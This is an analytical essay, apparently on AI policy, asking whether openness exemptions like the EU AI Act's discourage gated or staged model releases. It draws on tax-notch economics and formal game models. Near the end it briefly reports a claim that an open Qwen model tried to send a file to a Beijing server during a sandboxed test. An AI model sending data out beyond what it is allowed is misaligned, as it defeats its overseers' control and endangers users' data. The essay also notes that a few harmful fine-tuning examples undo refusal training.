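# Do openness exemptions push AI developers away from staged or gated releases?

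## The options between closed and open release, and the rules that reward openness

An openness exemption removes or lightens a legal duty for developers who release an AI model openly. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a developer who publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the documentation duties that other developers have. A company can also let people use a model through a website without giving out copies, limit access to researchers, or release the model in stages and check for problems between them. Exemptions like the EU's generally do not cover these intermediate options, which may make developers less willing to use them.

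### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

A large AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to process inputs and generate outputs (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but their weights can be copied like any other file. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer, or alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples.

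A developer cannot recall copies of model weights it has released openly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on servers it controls, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August and which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users from finding it, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

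Safeguards are also easy to remove. Users can turn off a filter that sits outside the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is only slightly more durable, because a small number of harmful examples can undo it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

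Hardware limits who can exploit open weights. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $200,000. But a professional team needs to strip the safeguards from a model only once, and can then post the result for less skilled users to download.

Tse and colleagues describe the release of weights as one-way, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. A developer who is unsure how dangerous a model is can therefore keep both options open by waiting, which is the basic argument for releasing in steps.

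### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gave an early classification of the options between a private model and a public one. Solaiman sorted systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable, and fully open. She treated gating as a separate choice, so a developer who hosted a model or offered it for download still had to decide whether to give access to everyone or only to selected people. The table below follows her general order but divides the levels more finely by gates and licences, because exemptions depend on those features.

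| Option | What the developer can still see | What it can still change | What it can still revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use | Everything | Everything |
| Hosted interface open to the public | Queries, and accounts where users log in | The model, its filters and its rules, for all users at once | Any account, or the whole service |
| Hosted access for selected users | Queries, with a vetted person behind each account | The same, and the terms for each user | Any user's access |
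| Weights for approved researchers | Who received a copy, then only what they disclose | Later versions only | Permission to use the copy, but not the copy |
| Download behind a form | What people entered in the form | Later versions, and the form | Future downloads, and permission where the terms allow |
| Public download with licence limits | Download counts and whatever users post publicly | Later versions and their licence | Permission for users who break the terms, if it finds them |
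| Free and open-source release | Download counts and whatever users post publicly | Later versions only | In practice, nothing |

A developer has nearly complete control over a model that stays on servers it controls, but outsiders can study the model less. If the model is used only internally, nobody outside the company can examine it. A chat site, or an application programming interface (API) through which other companies' software sends requests, lets people submit inputs and read outputs, and some APIs also allow fine-tuning. The developer can also choose who gets access. When OpenAI first offered its GPT-3 models, people needed approval to use them, and outside developers needed approval for applications they built on top. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that such vetting can replace cruder measures. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could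 turn away people who want the model for that purpose instead of removing medicine from the training data.

Approved researchers who receive the weights can do much more, since some research on how models work internally requires the weights. The developer knows who these researchers are and can hold them to an agreement. A download form is a looser version of the same arrangement. The form may require proof of identity or only an email address and a click, so two gated releases can differ greatly in how many people they keep out.

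Developers can also limit use through a licence without screening who downloads the model. For example, anyone may download Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and use it commercially, but companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before offering it to others as a hosted service, as IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Such terms are hard to enforce against people willing to ignore them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence prohibited it. A free and open-source licence, in the EU's sense, removes these limits and lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A release can meet that standard and still withhold the training data, which is why many researchers prefer to call such models "open-weight".

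Staged release has no row in the table because it moves a model from one row to another over time. OpenAI released GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, publishing four sizes in turn and studying misuse as it went. Z.AI instead gradually gave more people access. It presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 with the weights held back, had vetted security partners test the model, and published the weights on 28 August. Tse and colleagues and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, both describe this sequence. A leak can cut the process short. Stability AI planned to run its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service for a while before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

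### Gated weights and gated hosted access

"Researcher-only access" can mean that an approved scientist downloads the weights or logs in to a server where the weights stay. Discussions of gating often conflate these two arrangements, which give the developer very different powers.

Shevlane explains the difference by noting that a model is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without having the file. A developer can therefore let researchers use the model without giving them the weights, and close the account of anyone who misuses it. If a researcher who has the weights misuses the model, the developer can complain, sue or withhold the next version, but the researcher's copy will still work.

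Holding back part of the information does not solve the problem either. Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive outputs. Some users could not use it without that code, but others found a substitute online and had the whole system. Shevlane concludes that withholding information cannot separate good uses from bad ones, since the same knowledge serves both.

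Solaiman called gated downloads technically unreliable for a related reason, which is that researchers share things with colleagues, but still thought them worth having as a barrier. That seems fair. A gate on the weights can screen the first recipients and may delay wider distribution, but it works only as long as every recipient cooperates. A gate on a hosted model keeps working even after the developer admits someone it shouldn't have.

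The hosted version has its own drawbacks. Researchers can run only the tests the interface permits, and the company decides who may look for faults in its product. Shevlane suggests that developers could let academics test a model's internals without giving them a copy of it, and that outside bodies or regulators could take over decisions about access.

Casper and colleagues also review three technical ways to release a model while keeping some control over it. A developer can split the model so that some layers run on the user's device and the rest on a server, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers, and constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. The developer can instead lock the model to particular secure hardware, which many smaller users could not afford. Or it can publish the model in encrypted form and remain the only party able to encrypt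 the inputs the model accepts, but current methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while the largest open-weight models have a trillion or more. For now, then, a developer who wants lasting control over a frontier model has to host it.

### How openness exemptions work

The AI Act's exemption covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and go into many products. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, providers get exceptions from the transparency-related requirements if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Models that present a systemic risk do not get these exceptions. To qualify, a licence must grant the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, under the Commission guidelines that the law firm Slaughter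 and May summarises in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. US export law can also favour open release over selective sharing, because publishing a technology ends the control over it and sharing it selectively does not.

Lawmakers usually justify such exemptions on two grounds. Recital 102 of the EU AI Act says that openly licensed software and models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. It also treats a model with public weights and documentation as already highly transparent, so a transparency duty would achieve less.

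*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes the EU exemption as an implicit quid pro quo, in which developers get lighter regulation in return for giving the public something of value. The paper therefore lists sign-up forms and restrictive licences as techniques of "open-washing", by which a firm can get the lighter regulation while giving the public little. Tse and colleagues recommend something very similar, controlled download for approved users, as a safety measure for models whose risks are tolerable only with precautions. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a form may protect a company's market position, the public, or both, and a rule based only on whether a form exists cannot distinguish these cases.

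The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an ongoing dispute over whether some open-weight models should get special exemptions or face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release.

### When an exemption counts as a push

An exemption pushes a developer away from intermediate release options only if the developer would have chosen one without the exemption. The right comparison is with a world where the same duties also apply to open releases.

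An exemption pushes a developer away from a gated or staged release only if the developer wanted one but valued it less than the compliance costs it could save by giving it up. Many developers don't fit this description. Some would have published their weights anyway, to win users or out of conviction, and simply receive the benefit. Others would have kept their models private and now publish them because of the exemption, as lawmakers hoped, so no intermediate release is lost. If the saving is small, or if developers care a great deal about limiting access, the exemption may displace very few gated or staged releases.

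Counting staged releases will not reveal how much openness exemptions discourage staging. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most-downloaded open-weight language models that ten organisations released in 2025, along with reports for several image and video generators. None of the reports mentioned staged deployment. They caution that a developer may use a safeguard without reporting it. Even if staging was that rare, commercial pressure could explain that rarity just as well as any law could.

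The term "intermediate options" can also mislead because it is so broad. It includes ordinary paid access to a hosted model, a form of structured access that the leading American companies sell on a large scale, so exemptions have not driven it out. Exemptions are more likely to drive out the options that developers adopt mainly out of caution or to help outside researchers, because those bring in little money to offset the cost of compliance.

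A developer who abandons such an option can move to full openness, dropping the form, the licence limits or the waiting period in order to qualify for the exemption. The exemption encourages this directly, since all it does is make open release cheaper. The developer can also move to full closure and give outsiders no access, or none beyond a paid product. An exemption can cause that only indirectly. For instance, exempt rivals might give away comparable models until a gated release with full compliance costs no longer seems worth the trouble. A developer that has published the weights to save on compliance cannot go back to a gate if the model proves more dangerous than it expected. Closure can be reversed later, though outsiders cannot examine the model in the meantime.

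## The case that exemptions penalise the middle

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model under a free and open-source licence, then decides to ask downloaders for proof of identity. If the law exempts only fully open releases, the developer loses the whole exemption by adding that one requirement. The developer would lose nothing more by also banning military use or delaying the release by a month. The argument that exemptions discourage intermediate options depends on the first restriction removing all the relief.

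### Notches in tax law

Economists call such a jump a notch, a point where a small change in behaviour causes a sudden change in cost or benefit. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, gives an example from Jerusalem's property tax. In 2010 the city charged 40.68 shekels per square metre in one zone for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones, with the higher rate applying to the whole flat. Exceeding the limit added about 1,680 shekels a year, even if the flat was only slightly larger. Slemrod repeats a story that some people bought two adjacent flats under the limit and knocked down the wall between them.

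Other notches depend on which category something falls into. Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, which led to a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. An openness exemption creates this second type of notch, since whether a model qualifies depends on its licence and what its developer publishes.

If people respond to a notch, they should gather just on the favourable side of the line and leave a gap just beyond it. The US Gas Guzzler Tax, for example, rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls, by about $800 per car at an average step. Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found in *Car notches* that manufacturers adjusted their ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment. If AI developers responded the same way, many models would have no restrictions and very few would have a single light one. The analogy is imperfect because a carmaker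 saves the tax on every car it sells, while the cost of documenting a model hardly grows with the number of downloads.

### The developer's choice in symbols

Let O be the value to a developer of releasing a model fully openly, G the value of a gated release, and K the value of keeping the weights closed and selling access. These values include revenue, reputation, help from outside programmers, and whatever importance the developer attaches to preventing misuse, but not the cost of legal compliance. Let C be the cost of complying with the duties that the exemption removes.

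If the duties applied to every release, the developer would compare O − C, G − C and K − C. Subtracting the same amount from each option leaves their order unchanged, so the developer would choose whatever it preferred in the first place. With the exemption, it compares O, G − C and K − C. A developer who prefers gating therefore switches to full openness when O is greater than G − C, which is the same as:

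**C > G − O**

The right-hand side is what the gate is worth to the developer.

Gated and closed releases both bear C here, so the exemption does not change the choice between them. A developer might also keep a model entirely in-house to escape the duties. But it would have the same reason to do so without the exemption, so the duties themselves cause the loss of that release.

Staged release is especially vulnerable to this penalty. A developer who plans to open a model fully after a two-week trial ends up in nearly the same position as one who opens it at once, so G − O is only the value of those two weeks. If the developer must comply before the first outside user gets access, the short trial carries the same compliance burden as a permanent gate. Basing the exemption only on how the model is finally released would remove this problem.

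### A worked example

The three developers below and all the numbers are invented. Amounts are in thousands of euros, and the exempted cost C is 100. The figures in brackets are what each developer has left after compliance costs.

| Developer | O | G | K | Choice if every release bears C | Choice if open release is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software company | 200 | 500 | 300 | Gated (400) | Gated (400) |
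| University laboratory | 450 | 500 | 300 | Gated (400) | Open (450) |
| Start-up seeking users | 600 | 400 | 200 | Open (500) | Open (600) |

The medical company values its gate at 300, perhaps because hospitals pay for a vetted product, so it keeps the gate even though removing it would save 100. The start-up would have published the weights anyway, so it gains 100 without changing its plans. Only the university laboratory changes its release, because it values its gate at 50 and can save 100 by removing it.

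How many developers behave like the laboratory depends on how many place a low value on their gates. Suppose 100 developers prefer gating and value it at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. About ten of them would switch to open release if C were 100, and about two if C were 20. But if half of them valued their gates at less than 20, fifty would switch even at the lower C. The average value of a gate is a poor guide to how many would switch, because a few companies with very profitable gates could raise the average without changing how many others are close to switching.

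The inequality also suggests that the exemption would lead developers to drop minor safeguards first and keep elaborate vetting schemes. A developer with an elaborate scheme probably has a strong reason for it, while one that asks for a name and an institution may regard the form as a minor precaution. Lawmakers who add to the duties on non-exempt models, perhaps to make them safer, also raise C and so strengthen the incentive to drop a gate.

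G − O measures only the gate's value to the developer, which can differ greatly from its value to everyone else. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a laboratory's objective as its profit minus the share of misuse harm it takes into account. Suppose the university's gate prevents harm worth 400 and the university counts a tenth of that. The gate is then worth 40 to the university for the harm it prevents, plus 10 for other reasons. The university saves 100 by removing the gate, and other people bear an extra 360 in harm.

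A developer may also restrict a model more than is good for the public. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and gives the company usage data whether or not it improves security. An exemption that pushes such a developer towards openness could be an improvement.

### A formal model of an openness threshold

*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, analyses a similar choice as a game between a "generalist", who owns a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", who can adapt it to a particular field. A preprint of the work, *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), contains the proofs.

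Before the game begins, the generalist has brought the model to a baseline performance, α₀. A regulator has announced a threshold θ, between 0 and 1, above which a model counts as open source, and a penalty p for models below it. Although the authors call p a penalty, it represents the cost of complying with duties from which open models are exempt, so it plays the part of C. The players then move in this order:

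1. They bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue from the closed part of the model.
2. The generalist chooses a level of openness, ω. At 0 it does not release the model, and at 1 it publishes every component without restrictions on use.
3. The specialist decides whether to adopt the model and how much to improve it, which brings performance to α₁.

The generalist's payoff is:

[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p, where p applies only if ω < θ

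The developer's payoff has three parts. The first is its income. Opening the model reduces the revenue the developer can earn from it but brings a reputational benefit, ε. The second is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, which rises with openness and performance. The third is the cost of hosting the model, at a rate c, which falls with openness because users start to run it themselves. Openness makes improvements cheaper for the specialist but shifts hosting costs onto it.

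Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards. They first work out how much the specialist would improve the model at each level of openness, and then which level the generalist would choose given those responses. Without regulation, a generalist with a strong model tends to keep it closed, because it earns enough without the specialist's help. Partial openness appears mainly with weaker models, which must be improved by the specialist to attract customers. Some developers in the game therefore choose partial openness for purely commercial reasons.

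A generalist never chooses a level just below θ, because moving up to the threshold changes revenue and costs by almost nothing but avoids the whole penalty p. This notch argument holds for any positive penalty, however small. A smaller penalty only narrows the range that the developer avoids.

Further from the threshold, the size of the penalty matters. The authors derive a cut-off below which the generalist pays the penalty and stays almost fully closed:

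p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

When the penalty is above the cut-off, the generalist opens the model exactly to openness level θ. The cut-off is higher for models with better baseline performance, so a penalty that persuades a generalist with a weak model to open it may not persuade one with a strong model.

The formula is reliable for this direction but not for exact amounts, because it assumes that the specialist improves the model equally under both choices. In the paper's example, α₀ is 0.1, c is 0.05, ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.6, and the generalist opens the model at a penalty of 0.05. The formula gives a cut-off above 0.1, which would mean the generalist stays closed. Comparing the two payoffs directly, with the specialist free to adjust, gives a cut-off of about 0.034.

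That example also shows how regulation could leave both players better off. Without regulation, the model stays almost closed, and the generalist earns 0.0478 and the specialist 0.0480. With the threshold and penalty, performance rises from about 0.10 to 0.27, and the payoffs rise to 0.0575 for the generalist and 0.1090 for the specialist. The generalist's bargained share rises from 0.53 to 0.97, but it applies only to the closed 40% of the model, so the specialist keeps about 61% of the product revenue.

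When the model is strong, regulation does not benefit both players. When α₀ is 1, a regulation that opens the model benefits the specialist at the generalist's expense. If the penalty is too low to open the model, the generalist pays it and stays closed, and both players lose with no gain in openness. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the generalist withdraws from the market.

For developers in the middle, the position of the threshold matters as much as the penalty. With θ at 0.6, developers who respond choose 0.6, an intermediate level of openness. With θ close to 1, they must choose between nearly full openness and accepting the penalty. A level well below θ can still be the generalist's best choice if it is valuable enough to justify the penalty p, so the model does not show that everything below the threshold disappears.

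### What the game leaves out

Qiu and colleagues measure openness on a single scale from 0 to 1, which is a serious limitation for questions about gating. A developer who withholds its training data and one who checks the identity of downloaders both score lower, although only the second has a safeguard. Solaiman's classification, on which they base their scale, avoids this problem by keeping gating separate.

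The generalist in the game also never restricts a model out of caution. It weighs revenue, reputation and costs. The authors assume that more openness and better performance are generally good, though they acknowledge that a real regulator would have to consider safety. The duties behind p also benefit nobody in the game, so the game cannot show whether the public loses when a developer escapes them. As evidence, the authors show that higher-rated models have tended to have a larger share of closed components, from none for Pythia to 92% for Gemini. This fits their account of an unregulated market but does not test how developers respond to an exemption.

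Pushing developers out of the middle has another drawback when they face a competitor. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a requirement of full openness, which is equivalent to a notch with a C too large for any developer to bear. In the paper's model, a business customer learns how to work with an established developer's model, so switching to a rival becomes less attractive. When this learning is strong, the developer does best with a low fee and partial openness. The low fee encourages use, and the limits on openness keep the rival's model from becoming too easy to adopt.

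If the law then forces full openness, the developer can no longer keep the customer, so it raises its fee while the customer is still there. The customer may adapt the model less than before, even though the model is more open, and under some conditions overall welfare falls. The problem can disappear if the customer can take its experience to the rival's model. An exemption is milder than a requirement because a developer can decline it. Developers that gain this much from partial openness have a large G − O, so they would probably decline.

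Qiu and colleagues' generalist also chooses its openness once, which rules out staged release. Commey's model allows for it, and includes misuse. It compares four policies for a model that could help both attackers and defenders: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release with default safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Early access gives defenders a head start only if they put protections in place before attackers get a comparable model elsewhere and before the public release. With defenders deploying at a rate μ, attackers finding substitutes at a rate λ and a window of τ years, the probability of this is:

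μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

At Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, the best window is 1.72 years, which gives defenders about a 72% chance of a head start. A two-week window gives them about a 9% chance. If an exemption leads a developer to skip two weeks of early access, the lost protection may therefore be small, although a short trial can still reveal faults the developer can fix before publishing.

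Commey also ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, and early access for defenders in 31.3%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen. With wider ranges, early access falls to about 24%. Even so, staged release was best under a fair variety of assumptions, so a rule that discouraged it could do harm.

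The harm from an exemption depends on what developers do instead of staging their releases. In Commey's baseline case, early access scores −1.067 on a scale of social welfare, immediate release with safeguards −1.112, and minimally restricted release −1.955. Replacing early access with immediate release with safeguards therefore lowers welfare by only 0.045, while replacing it with minimally restricted release lowers welfare by about twenty times as much. A developer who gives up staging to qualify for an exemption can still avoid the worst result, because a free and open-source licence allows the developer to include default safeguards, even though it also lets users remove them.

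### Restructuring a release to fit the exemption

Developers may also change how they present or organise a release while keeping much of their control over it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* uses the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The paper sorts the ways to do this under the EU AI Act into three groups: trying to fall outside the Act altogether, to qualify for an exemption, or to land in a less regulated category. The second group includes recasting a commercial project as open source or as scientific research. Japan did the latter with whaling, killing about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international hunting rules.

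Some of the techniques would leave a model open in name only. A firm could publish weights that need hardware few others can afford, or omit the safety classifiers and other tools that make a model usable in practice. These techniques are poor substitutes for a gated release. An expensive hardware requirement selects users by budget, so it keeps out a small hospital but lets in a well-funded criminal group. Developers might still largely hold back competitors this way, but they could not screen out dangerous users. The exemption may therefore be hardest on developers whose restrictions were meant for safety.

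The research exemption could instead encourage gated releases. It covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and it does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company that wanted to limit a model to researchers might try to rely on this exemption instead of removing the gate.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* offers these strategies as hypotheses. It includes only conduct that would be lawful, contrary to the Act's purpose and financially worthwhile. It relies largely on precedents from other fields because it found little documented avoidance of the Act itself. The paper makes a good case that firms could restructure their releases in this way, but it cannot show how often they do.

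### How large the exempted cost must be

This argument depends on C, the cost of the exempted duties. If C is very small, hardly any developers will change their release plans because of the notch. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000, or add up to 17% to development costs, but these concern the AI Act in general. The open-source exemption removes only some of the duties on general-purpose models, and a developer who uses it must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. C in Europe could therefore be much lower than these estimates.

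This objection is very strong for a large company. When a release decision affects hundreds of millions of euros in revenue, O and G will rarely be close enough for the cost of documentation to decide between them. Models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk are not exempt, so for them C is zero and any shortage of gated releases must have another cause.

The objection is weaker for a university group or a small non-profit. Such a developer may earn nothing from a gate and have no legal staff, so even modest paperwork can cost more than the gate is worth to it. If its duties are unclear, it may also have to pay a lawyer to find out what they are. C can be much larger under other laws, such as US export controls, which stop applying once the technology is published.

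A low C also limits the damage because a developer who drops a gate to save a few thousand euros cannot have cared much about it. If the gate was a form that anyone could complete with a false name, it probably protected few people. The loss is serious when the gate works well and mostly benefits people other than the developer. That might be true of a small laboratory that has a model with one hazardous ability and personally knows most of the researchers who want access.

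Not everyone responds to a notch, even when they would clearly benefit. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, studied tax records from Pakistan, where some people could have kept more money by earning slightly less. Many taxpayers had incomes just below the cut-offs, but most of those who would have kept more by earning less did not adjust. They concluded that notches produce large responses even among people who are not very sensitive to tax, and that the responses would be far larger without obstacles to adjusting. A developer can delete a download form more easily than an employee can change their income, which suggests a stronger response, but the developer must first know that the exemption exists and that the form disqualifies it.

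## The case that other forces decide how models are released

On the sceptical view, what a company sells decides how it releases its models. A developer may know exactly which restriction would disqualify it from the exemption and keep the restriction anyway, because far more is at stake in a release than the cost of preparing some documents. 李 (2026), in *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？*, attributes the supply of open weights to the business interests of many companies rather than to anyone's goodwill. If one company stops releasing weights, others will still profit from releasing theirs.

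### Why companies release weights

Nvidia earns its money from the chips that AI models run on. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep-learning research there, says in ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI* that its work on open models is "not charity", and gives two reasons for it. The first is that Nvidia needs to know how AI is changing in order to design future chips, and it learns this best by building models and having real users try them. The second is that every team that builds on an open model may become a customer for computing power. He made the same argument in a 2025 Nvidia podcast, where his colleague Jonathan Cohen added that customers get the benefit of a faster chip by buying it, but can benefit from a better training method only if Nvidia publishes it.

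Open release may also help with recruitment. Catanzaro says it keeps Nvidia's researchers connected to the wider community. He does not mention hiring, but that connection probably makes the company more attractive to work for.

Alibaba uses its Qwen models to sell cloud services. Until August 2026, it charged developers to run Qwen on its cloud but mostly let them run it free in their own data centres, according to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026). Developers who tried the free weights and did not want to manage the hardware could become paying customers.

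Meta's reasons have more to do with its rivals. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. In an accompanying essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*. Nolan adds that Meta may have wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Giving away a model can hurt competitors who charge for theirs, and it costs Meta less than it would cost them because Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Zuckerberg had acknowledged this self-interest in a 2024 essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*, which said that Meta must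 avoid depending on a competitor's closed ecosystem.

National strategy appears in many of these statements. In July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and other companies signed an open letter published by NVIDIA. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) presents open models as a way to spread American AI through the economy. Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, another signatory, makes a similar case for other countries in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). He notes that three providers handle about 88% of the AI requests that American businesses send through commercial interfaces. He treats investment in domestic open models as a matter of economic sovereignty.

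Companies that want government support have reason to stress the national interest, so these statements may exaggerate its role. The commercial motives are easier to believe, since a company gains little by falsely claiming that it releases models openly out of self-interest.

### Why companies withhold weights

Companies can usually earn more from a good model by selling access to it than by releasing its weights. Nolan writes that Llama, Meta's earlier open-weight family, gave the company influence while its rivals captured more revenue. Reuters reported, in a story carried by WDEZ, that Meta changed strategy after developers received Llama 4 poorly in 2025. The company began to favour models it could keep proprietary and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*.

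Alibaba made a similar change in November 2026. It withheld the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and sold access at $1.50 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Revenue is the obvious explanation, though secrecy may have mattered too.

Some developers publish the weights and charge only the largest users. Businesses with annual sales above $20 million must negotiate a separate agreement with the Chinese company Moonshot to sell its Kimi K3 model as a service. Moonshot's share of the revenue can reach 30%, as 凤凰网 reports. Alibaba planned comparable terms for Qwen3.8-Max, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026).

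Hosting also protects trade secrets and lets a company monitor use and exclude people who misuse the model. TIME listed these in 2024 as advantages of the approach taken by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta has cited safety as well. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, unnamed sources told Axios that Meta wanted to keep parts of its new models proprietary and check for new safety risks before releasing open versions (*Scoop*, 2026). When Meta released Muse Spark Open that October, it said that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of its internal risk framework (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*).

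Liability may add to this caution, because someone harmed by an altered copy could try to sue the original developer. Open weights also let competitors test a model and publish what they find. Stan mentions that in October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

### How much an exemption from paperwork is worth to a large company

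The EU exemption mainly saves a developer from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on its model. The highest compliance cost estimate in *Red Teaming AI Policy* was €400,000, and that was for the AI Act in general. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) puts revenue from Alibaba's AI-related products at 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to more than €400,000 every half hour.

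The comparison somewhat overstates the sceptics' case, because revenue is not profit and Alibaba would earn much of this revenue however it released Qwen. But if a release decision changed that revenue by only 1%, the difference would still be about $27 million a quarter.

Under Moonshot's licence, a business with $20 million in sales of Kimi K3 could owe Moonshot $6 million a year if the top rate applied to all of those sales. That is more than ten times the highest estimate of compliance costs. A free and open-source licence in the EU's sense cannot include such a charge, so Moonshot gave up any claim to the exemption by adding it. This is imperfect evidence, because a model as capable as Kimi K3 may count as a systemic-risk model and have no exemption to lose.

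The timing of Meta's decisions also supports the sceptics. Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023, well before the AI Act came into force, then turned away from open weights and back again in 2025 and 2026. The Act contained the exemption throughout both reversals, so it alone cannot explain them.

Most of this evidence, though, concerns whether a company publishes its weights. A company that has already decided to publish them for commercial reasons must still decide whether to make users fill in a form or to ban certain uses. Much less money may depend on that second choice, so a small legal saving is more likely to affect it. But commercial motives can also push in the same direction as the exemption. Nvidia replaced its own licences with a standard one from the Linux Foundation because, according to Catanzaro, models are easier to adopt under a licence developers already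 trust. A company that removes a restriction may therefore qualify for an exemption without having sought it.

Large companies do care about some laws. The signatories of the July letter ask for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared training resources, and no "premature restrictions on open models". Zuckerberg complains about disadvantages in training data. Nvidia warned in its annual report, quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia Nemotron*, that American limits on supporting Chinese open models would hurt its business. Such rules could cut off a company's data, products or customers, so they matter far more to it than documentation requirements. The case that exemptions have little effect on releases is therefore strong for exemptions from paperwork and much weaker for exemptions from duties that could block a release.

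### Whether regulation as a whole favours closed models

A stronger version of the sceptical view holds that regulation already disadvantages open weights, and that an exemption only removes part of this disadvantage. Rules on AI often require a developer to monitor its model, correct faults or withdraw it, which is much easier when the model is hosted than when its weights are public. Even the signatories of the July letter, who support open weights, concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

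EU lawmakers recognised that measures to comply with the AI Act may be harder to implement after a model is openly released. A recital reproduced in Castro's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* says that developers planning an open release should therefore contact regulators early.

This changes the comparison in the previous section, which assumed that the duties cost the same however a developer released its model. Let B be the extra cost of meeting the remaining duties once copies of the weights are outside the developer's control. The exemption saves an open developer C, so the open developer's legal advantage over one who hosts a model is C − B. If B is larger than C, hosting has the legal advantage even with the exemption.

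But B gives developers little reason to choose gated downloads over public ones. A developer cannot recall the copies it gives to approved researchers either, although it knows whom to warn. If B were the same for both kinds of download, it would not affect the choice between them, and dropping the gate would still save the full C. Heavy duties to monitor and correct a model therefore push developers away from both kinds of download and towards hosted access.

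The EU Act also fits the offsetting argument poorly, because its largest burdens and its open-source exemption apply to different models. According to *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), developers of systemic-risk models must assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and take corrective measures. They cannot get the exemption, so nothing offsets B. Developers of smaller models can get it but do not have these duties, so they have much less to offset.

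A model could lose its exemption after release. Castro points out that regulators could later classify models as systemic risks on grounds such as their number of users. A developer might publish an exempt model and, if it became popular, acquire duties that the developer could no longer fully carry out. A cautious developer might therefore host the model instead.

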